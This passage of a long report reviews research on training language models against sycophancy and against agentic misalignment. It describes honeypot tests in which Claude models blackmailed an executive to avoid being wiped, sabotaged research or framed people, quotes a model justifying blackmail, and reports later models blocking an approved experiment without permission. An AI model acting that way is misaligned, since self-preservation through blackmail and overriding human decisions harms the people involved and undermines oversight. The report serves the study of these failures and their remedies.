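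The models improved less on questions of opinion, which concerned politics, philosophy and language research. These questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often a model chose the answer that matched the user's views. After training, the models did so between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. A 62-billion-parameter model improved least, and a version of it with extra pretraining improved most. The smallest model improved by 8.8%, so the gain did not simply grow with size. The training data contained no questions of this kind either.

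With the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all the false sums that a user endorsed, but its answers were erratic without the filter. The smallest model did badly either way. The researchers left the largest model out of this comparison to save computing time.

The amount of synthetic data needed depended on the test. On the sums, a mixture with only 16% synthetic data considerably changed the larger models' answers. Higher shares made little further difference, except that removing the instruction data altogether made the results worse. On questions of opinion, a higher share of synthetic data almost always reduced sycophancy further. Longer training did not help. Answers to the sums changed most in the first 500 steps, and after 1,000 steps the models slowly began to match users' opinions more often again.

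The training did little damage to other abilities. Scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by −1.6% to +0.6%. Another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed them by −3.6% to +0.7%, so any further training could cause losses this small.

However, the test used only false sums, so a model that contradicted every user would have had a perfect score. Wei and colleagues tried to add true sums but found that the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion. They also noticed no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Bard in preliminary tests. Chatbots have since flattered users in many ordinary conversations, so multiple-choice questions like these are probably a poor guide to how a chatbot gives advice.

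### The same template in reverse

A later independent project used almost the same template to make a model *more* sycophantic. It fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on claims the model could already judge as true or false, with training answers that depended on who was asking. In one version, the model learned to agree with young users and disagree with old ones, whether or not the claim was true. All the fine-tuning in the project cost about $6.

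In the hardest test, every young user was wrong and every old user was right. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the young users from 56% to 93% and lowered its agreement with the old users from 100% to 0%. It also made the model less accurate when the prompt contained no opinion. The original model judged 94% of the claims correctly, but a version trained to favour one gender judged only about a third as many correctly.

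The effect varied. When the data favoured users from one hemisphere, the model's agreement with users from the other hemisphere stayed near 50%. In another small experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-14B to agree with users who shared its preferences on neutral topics such as fruit, and to disagree with those who did not. With balanced data, this behaviour did not carry over to unrelated topics.

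A developer could still create such a link by accident, for instance if the only angry users in the synthetic conversations are the ones who are wrong.

### Anthropic's training on relationship advice

Requests for personal advice rarely contain a claim that a program can label as true or false. Anthropic's study of personal guidance describes a way to build synthetic conversations without such labels. The researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

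Sycophancy was most common in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships and 9% overall. The researchers focused on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. By their percentages, about 4,500 conversations were about relationships and roughly 1,100 of those were sycophantic, a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample. Claude often agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

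Anthropic partly attributes the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to Claude giving in under pressure. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If those two rates applied in every domain, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point, so most of the gap between domains must have another cause. Perhaps users' accounts of relationships are more one-sided, or Claude is especially likely to give in to pushback in these conversations.

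To create training data, the researchers identified how users pressure Claude, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. This method doesn't require example answers for Claude to imitate, which is useful because counsellors rarely challenge clients openly in transcripts.

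Anthropic doesn't explain how it used the grades in training. If it rewarded the better response in each pair, the most useful scenarios would be those where one response gave in to the user and the other did not. A model that gives in 25% of the time would produce such a pair in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of scenarios, while one that gives in 98% of the time would do so in only about 4%. This method would suit a model that already resists pressure fairly often, but a much more sycophantic one would probably need examples to imitate first.

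Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In a technique called prefilling, each model received part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and then continued it. This is harder than starting a new conversation because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

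Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in guidance overall, although the synthetic scenarios covered only relationships. Mythos Preview, another new model trained on these scenarios, also improved. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. The older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

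Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the synthetic scenarios. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic had no otherwise identical model trained without the scenarios for comparison. The test conversations also came from users who chose to send feedback, and Anthropic selected them because earlier models had failed, so the results don't show how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use.

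Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations, and people checked only a small subset of its judgements. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of how to answer an upset user, training could reinforce the mistake and the test could reward it. The test also measures only sycophancy, so a model that rejected everything users told it would rarely be penalised.

### Pushing back too much

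Anthropic had already encountered the opposite problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports that it emphasised pushback when training the model, and that users in testing could find this excessive. When continuing older conversations, Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic had reduced the tendency. The researchers hadn't limited this test to conversations that had gone wrong, so its figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.7. In a separate test with simulated users, all three models scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic sees a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy, so training a chatbot to be warmer could also make it more sycophantic.

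Some users had similar complaints about Claude Opus 4.8, which followed Opus 4.7 by about six weeks. Gizmodo quotes a Reddit user who called it "too honest". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that Anthropic went quite far in training it to be honest and avoid sycophancy, but had not found it too harsh. Such impressions vary a lot between users. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thezvi recalls that Opus 4.7 often seemed sycophantic, while many others reported that it was hostile. These complaints are weak evidence about the effect of synthetic disagreements, because a blunt reply can be correct and because Anthropic reportedly made Opus 4.8 more honest partly by leaving out some business-related fine-tuning.

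### Ignoring users who are right

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that training against sycophancy can go too far. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on synthetic data like Wei and colleagues'. They then tested them on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with the user suggesting the correct answer but admitting to being unsure. The fine-tuned models accepted the correction only 27% to 47% of the time. They report no figure for the untouched models, but models that were only told to think step by step accepted it 61% to 75% of the time.

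The design of the synthetic data may explain this. The template makes the user's opinion unrelated to whether the claim is true, and the filter keeps only claims that the model already classifies correctly. Ignoring the user's opinion is therefore the best policy throughout the training data. Outside that data, people who correct a chatbot are presumably right more often than chance, especially when the chatbot has made a mistake.

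Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both problems in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a note containing evidence for the right answer. They trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Some pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and others rewarded correcting a wrong answer when given evidence.

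The table shows how training changed Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. "Caving" means abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and "correcting" means fixing a wrong one after reading the note.

| Test | Caving, pressure pairs only | Correcting, pressure pairs only | Caving, both kinds of pair | Correcting, both kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
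| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only on pressure reduced caving on every test, but on fact-checking the loss of useful corrections was larger than the reduction in caving. Using both kinds of pair avoided this loss, though the model then caved more often on mathematics. Training only on pressure also led to trade-offs on three of the four tests for two of the other models. Qwen3-8B seldom caved before training, and the same training made it cave more on all four tests. Even with both kinds of pair, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test failed to improve in both respects. Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with SFT on the preferred responses.

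Whether a more stubborn model gives more correct answers depends on how often users are right. Suppose that users object to 100 answers. Before training, the model abandons 50% of its correct answers and fixes 60% of its wrong ones. After training, those figures fall to 20% and 15%. If 80 of the original answers were correct, training raises the number of correct final answers from 52 to 67. If only 40 were correct, it lowers the number from 56 to 41. If 60 were correct, the number stays the same. A benchmark in which users are always wrong would favour the stubborn model.

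### Whether the two behaviours can be separated

Some current models seem to resist good evidence along with bad. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with an assertion that contradicted the model's own answer. The assertion was correct for half the questions. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted the asserted answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Testing only with mistaken users would therefore have made Opus 5 look better than it was.

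This comparison can't show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 stubborn, because the two models differ in many ways. A model that is more confident in its own answers would resist any contradiction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model, mentions a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

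Shapira and colleagues argue that giving in to users is part of a model's general tendency to revise its answers when new information appears. To test whether the models were trying to please, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. In open models, disabling a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Instructing models in the prompt not to be sycophantic had a similar side effect.

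Such prompts can also make a model evasive. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examined how models answered users with false beliefs. With reasoning switched off, an instruction against sycophancy moved DeepSeek and Doubao from correct answers to expressions of uncertainty at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. These shifts were less common with reasoning switched on.

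Reasoning may make it easier to reduce caving without reducing useful corrections. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish reasoning, the two behave like a single tendency to change the answer, but they separate when it has enough room to reason. Beigi and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning steps that brought them closer to the correct answer. These models accepted 65% to 80% of users' correct suggestions. They also stayed truthful 43% to 50% of the time when a user's question contained an error, compared with 20% to 24% for the models fine-tuned on synthetic disagreements. Telling the untrained models to think step by step mostly made them more sycophantic.

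These experiments used questions with known answers. In personal advice, pushback often contains evidence that nobody can check. A user who replies that their partner has apologised and repaid the money is pressuring the chatbot but also giving it relevant information. In Anthropic's scenarios, a large amount of one-sided detail counts as a form of pressure, so training on them could teach Claude to discount such facts. In the conversation about text messages, Opus 4.7 did use what the user had told it. A developer could test this more systematically with pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user's objection adds a fact that should change the advice. A well-trained chatbot would change its advice only when the objection adds such a fact.

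## Filling a gap in safety training: Anthropic's experiments on agents

Anthropic's relationship scenarios closely resemble the conversations it wanted to improve. A developer can't write such scenarios for every situation, and what a model learns in chats may not carry over when it works as an agent, using tools such as email instead of only talking to a user. Anthropic ran into this problem with its 2025 model family, Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed people in simulated offices. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the most efficient remedy they found was a small set of conversations in which Claude only gives advice.

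### The blackmail, sabotage and framing tests

The researchers used honeypots, invented situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to do wrong. In the blackmail test, the model works as an agent with a goal such as serving American interests. While reading company emails, it learns that an executive called Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that he is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let itself be wiped. Another test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and a third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

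Models that chose blackmail often argued for it explicitly. One wrote that it couldn't serve American interests after a shutdown. It also wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, so it hadn't missed the ethical problem, but it went ahead because the stakes were high.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the scenarios, so the pretraining data couldn't have included accounts of them. The models may still have identified such a contrived story as a possible test.

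### Why Claude fell back on its prior

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 behaved badly mainly because its safety training had a gap in coverage, though the training might also have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, or training for other abilities might have had a harmful side effect. Almost all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used Claude for chatting. They believe that in an unfamiliar agent setting, the model fell back on its pretraining prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI would probably do next in such a story. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction in which AIs turn on people.

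To test this explanation, the researchers changed the AI's name in a sabotage test about cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. The task and the temptation stayed the same, so some of the model's good behaviour seems to depend on playing the character called Claude. However, it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so losing the character can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

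Two later results also fit the diagnosis. Better safety data reduced misalignment, and so did documents that changed what the model expected of AIs in general. The researchers add that further reinforcement learning didn't undo these gains, which they take as evidence that Claude's other training didn't cause the misalignment. This argument is weaker, because they ran the reinforcement learning only on tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on coding, say, had encouraged the bad behaviour.

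### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers tried to fill the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant did not take the unethical option. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers think that this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what an agent should do in such situations.

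They then changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. They removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude then discussed the ethics of the situation more often in its responses, and training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

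| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

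Two training transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, an AI is assessing damage to a ship's propeller when staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. The AI analyses the repair at length and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In the other, written with the instruction, an AI could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison. It explains that this would be deception, agrees that the comparison is flawed, and decides to object through the proper channels.

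In Wang and colleagues' terms, the explanation adds distinguishing evidence. An AI that mostly continues with the repair might be following a rule against harming others or just concentrating on its task. A model that was only concentrating on its task would be unlikely to explain carefully why falsifying data is wrong.

The researchers found much the same result when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain it. But the instruction called for openness and deference as well as reasoning, so the responses may also have differed in what the AI chose to do. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of making better decisions. "Reasoning" here means the explanation that users can read. For all these datasets, the researchers switched off Claude's extended thinking,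 the separate reasoning it can write before a reply.

They also tried the opposite kind of instruction, which described a ruthless AI that stops at nothing to achieve its goals. They left it in the prompt during training, in front of well-behaved responses, and this lowered the misalignment rate further. The model is presumably less likely to behave well after such an instruction, so training on good responses has to change it more.

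Selecting examples only by the agent's actions can make a model worse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training on records of agents working from harmless instructions. A model trained on records written by Claude leaked information in 11.0% of tests, and one trained on records written by Gemini in 15.5%, compared with 4.6% before training. Both generators had the same tasks and instructions, so the difference must have come from how each one worked through the tasks.

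### Advice that changes what an agent does

Training on situations like the tests can fix the behaviour the tests measure but leave the underlying problem in place, which the tests can then no longer detect. The researchers therefore looked for out-of-distribution training data, meaning data that differed from the tests in some respect that matters.

In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution. In one example, someone responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity complains that staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the user asks whether a limit of 20% or 25% would be better. Claude gently pushes back and declines to name a figure.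 It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests that a faster approval process might solve the problem without giving the software more authority. It also says that a famous attack on a different kind of infrastructure is a poor reason to change the limit.

After training on 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the honeypots as it had after training on 85 million tokens of situations like them. The paper's introduction gives the resulting misalignment rate as zero, while its comparison of dataset variants implies about 1%. The model had learned to apply to itself the sort of judgement it had practised on other people's problems. When a model trained this way found out about Kyle's affair, it listed five options and rejected blackmail, reasoning that an AI willing to blackmail its operators is the kind that people should shut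 down.

The researchers produced the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into smaller sections for different prompts to address.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
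5. Claude wrote a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this work because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail and similar behaviour. Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, almost as high as the 22% before any of this training, even though Claude had already been told in step 5 to follow the constitution.

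It is not clear whether the rewrite helped by adding reasons or by correcting bad advice. Reasons are the more plausible explanation for the honeypot transcripts, where the assistant had always behaved well. Either way, 3 million tokens are enough for a developer only if a person or a model has carefully revised every response.

### Tests that the training did not resemble

Anthropic also has an automated assessment that covers a much wider range of bad behaviour than the three honeypots. Training on situations like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the assessment's held-out measures. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on at least ten times as much honeypot data. The researchers used an older version of the assessment, and the model that wrote the advice was also a Claude model, but this result is still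 their best evidence that the trained model learned something general from the advice.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak further evidence for the experiments' findings.

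### Tools that nobody needs

Coverage also depends on the format of the training data. In Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness, a user typically made a harmful request or tried to trick the model, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the users' messages but added definitions of tools the model could call and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that seemed to justify the harmful request. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still had little in common with the work of an agent acting alone.

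A model trained on a mixture of old and altered tasks improved faster on the honeypots than one trained on the old tasks alone. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they describe the experiment; the second description is probably safer. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it's unclear how much the tool definitions contributed. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to include tools in some of the examples of a behaviour. If none of the examples have tools, the model may learn to limit the behaviour to conversations without them. A developer who teaches a chatbot to question bad plans could include some conversations where a calendar or a search tool is available but irrelevant.

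### Changing the prior with documents

If a model falls back on its prior when its training doesn't cover a situation, a developer can try to improve the prior. The researchers did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, stories and similar texts about how an AI behaves. They trained a pretrained model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on general chats so that it could hold a conversation. For comparison, they trained another model on the chats alone.

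Anthropic started with 14 million tokens of fiction. The researchers gave a pretrained model the constitution and an introduction claiming that Claude had written stories about a superintelligent AI that followed that constitution. The model then wrote such a story. Training on these stories significantly reduced misalignment, even though they weren't about blackmail or anything resembling the tests.

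To teach the constitution itself, the researchers needed many varied documents. They had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divide these into several thousand subtypes. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype, a fresh instance of Claude revised each one, and a final stage scored them and discarded the poor ones. The instructions asked for some neutral and critical documents too, but any words attributed to Claude had to agree with the constitution. Training on more than 300 million tokens of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

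The best mixture, which emphasised positive fiction more, lowered it from 65% to 19%. Some of these stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries, dealt calmly with difficult conversations and didn't criticise itself too harshly. Fiction let the researchers narrate the AI's motives as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 such stories cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have done as well.

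The 19% blackmail rate can't be compared directly with the 1% from difficult advice, because the two experiments started with different models. Apart from the documents, the model that went from 65% to 19% had received only general chat training. The model trained on difficult advice was Claude Sonnet 4, which already had Anthropic's full safety training. The 1% is also an average over three tests, while the 19% covers only blackmail.

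### The same content as chats

The researchers converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the document. Training on the documents led to better recall of the constitution and fewer fabrications about it than training on the chats. On open-ended questions about values, the documents had only a slight advantage.

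Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models acquire most of their knowledge from pretraining documents and learn from chats mainly how to use it. A chat answer that contains unfamiliar facts could teach the model that the facts are true, or that assistants make things up when asked about the subject. The researchers concede that they don't fully understand the result. If their hypothesis is right, documents are a good way to teach a model new facts about what an assistant is supposed to be like, and conversations are still a natural way to practise the behaviour.

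A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. In these experiments, models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, so they had learned more than the wording. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the renaming experiment, since in both cases the model has learned how Claude behaves without always behaving as Claude.

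To find out whether the benefits last, the researchers put four versions of a Haiku-sized model through reinforcement learning. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those had then trained on high-quality conversations, about harmlessness in one case and Claude's values in the other. The three versions trained on documents kept their initial lead throughout, and reinforcement learning improved them further. All of this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it was the kind most likely to preserve the gains, and long training on mathematics or coding would be a harder test.

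### Model spec midtraining

Documents can also determine what a model learns from later conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on documents about an assistant that preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

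The chats about cheese didn't favour either value, so each model adopted the one that its documents had already made more likely.

The researchers call this method model spec midtraining. A "model spec" is another name for a document like Claude's constitution. They also applied the method to a more serious problem, using a test that resembles Anthropic's blackmail scenario. In the test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then on single-turn conversations that followed it and included written-out reasoning.

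The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on the conversations without the documents left it at 48% and 14%, so the documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and a smaller one to Qwen3, which already learned well from conversations. In a comment on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the method normally comes before instruction training, but the team wanted to see whether it could also fix models that had already been through it.

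Models trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate. This advantage can disappear when conversations are plentiful. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misalignment rate came close to zero whether or not it had trained on the documents. The documents are therefore most useful for behaviours with few good examples, such as confronting users.

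Li and colleagues also lengthened a five-rule spec in two ways, by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding detailed subrules. Both versions reduced misalignment. One common failure was that a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. The corresponding figures for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%. Since the spec dealt directly with the motives that the test provokes, these results are weaker evidence about unforeseen situations than the results from Anthropic's stories.

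### Alignment pretraining

A developer could also include such documents from the start of pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well or badly depending on the version, and the documents explained why.

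The researchers tested the models on questions that describe a dilemma and offer a good and a bad option. They had written thousands of documents around each of the questions based on articles, but none for a separate set based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before chat training.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
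| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Removing talk of AI helped, which supports the idea that models pick up bad expectations from what people write about AI. Adding good examples helped much more. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't simply memorised answers, though these questions have the same two-choice format and the same kinds of dilemma.

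The effect also persisted after SFT and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in an extra stage at the very end worked nearly as well, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After chat training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with good examples throughout.

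Training on the documents made the models somewhat less capable. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% with ordinary text, 45% with good examples throughout training, and 47% when they came late in training. The losses varied by test. On a test of physical common sense, the model with good examples throughout scored 55%, compared with 66% for the model trained on ordinary text, but it followed instructions just as well. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of these differences may be chance.

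In the model with good examples, chat training slightly *increased* the rate of bad choices. The researchers attribute this to another gap in coverage, because their chat safety data dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the tests concerned deception and the pursuit of power. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is far simpler than working as an agent, which their small models couldn't do.

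### Outside tests of training on documents

Larger models and longer training have given less encouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment using Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training. They still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In tests of agents, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

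The results on chats were mixed. The copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, but both did better than the copy trained without documents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, so that the model learns more from later training. The documents were fictional scenarios that didn't discuss a constitution, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. It does show that after heavy reasoning training, a prior that holds up on simple questions can make little difference to agents.

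In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training data contains a few examples that contradict earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter that favours fairness or by lowest cost. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted in tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate dropped to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew.

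This agrees with the theory that only informative examples count. The other 8,028 assignments fit both principles, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning data that favoured one over the other, and they outweighed a prior built from 190 million tokens. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

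Baines and colleagues repeated parts of the model spec study and confirmed its main result, measuring misalignment rates of 3% and 11% in the released models, compared with 5% and 7% in the original. When 2% of the conversations for Qwen2.5 contradicted the spec, the rate rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still offered considerable protection, since the rate without them was 65%, but when 20% of the conversations contradicted the spec, the documents' benefit vanished. In a version of the cheese experiment on six small models, combining documents with chats had inconsistent effects. Models that learned one of the two values well often failed to learn the other.

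Their results also suggest that description alone does not fill gaps well. In the ship experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the documents covered all seven. Training on the documents raised the large model's adherence to the two undemonstrated rules from 19% to only 53%. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed those rules in action with documents that merely described them. The study mostly used one training run for each condition. The researchers also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones the study copied.

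Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots, but that score covers only those scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent in an AI laboratory disagrees with an experiment that its team has approved. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and the newer Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done. The researchers had searched for situations that produce failures, partly by testing on Opus 4.5, so these counts aren't estimates of how often it misbehaves in use. The runs do suggest that training an agent to reason about ethics won't by itself teach it when to leave a decision to others.

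The result of most practical interest is that 3 million tokens of advice can change how an agent behaves, but no one has independently replicated it on Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and say they lack systematic evidence on larger models. The closest work elsewhere is a Gemini project, described in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, that also combined documents with conversations.

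A developer could use the same combination to teach a chatbot to confront users, with documents that explain why an honest adviser speaks up and a small set of carefully revised conversations in which the chatbot does so. The ship experiment suggests that agreeable replies to bad plans elsewhere in the chat data could undo much of this training, even if they made up only 2% of the relevant examples. The developer would probably have to find and rewrite those replies too, or the chatbot might keep praising honesty while agreeing with its users.

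## When the wanted behaviour is overused: Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini

Fine-tuning on a rare behaviour can also make a model overuse it. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind had this problem while training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain good traits. The team describes the work in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal post that Baines and colleagues date to June 2026 and credit to Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda. In one early attempt, examples of asking for clarification taught the model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

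### From a list of traits to training data

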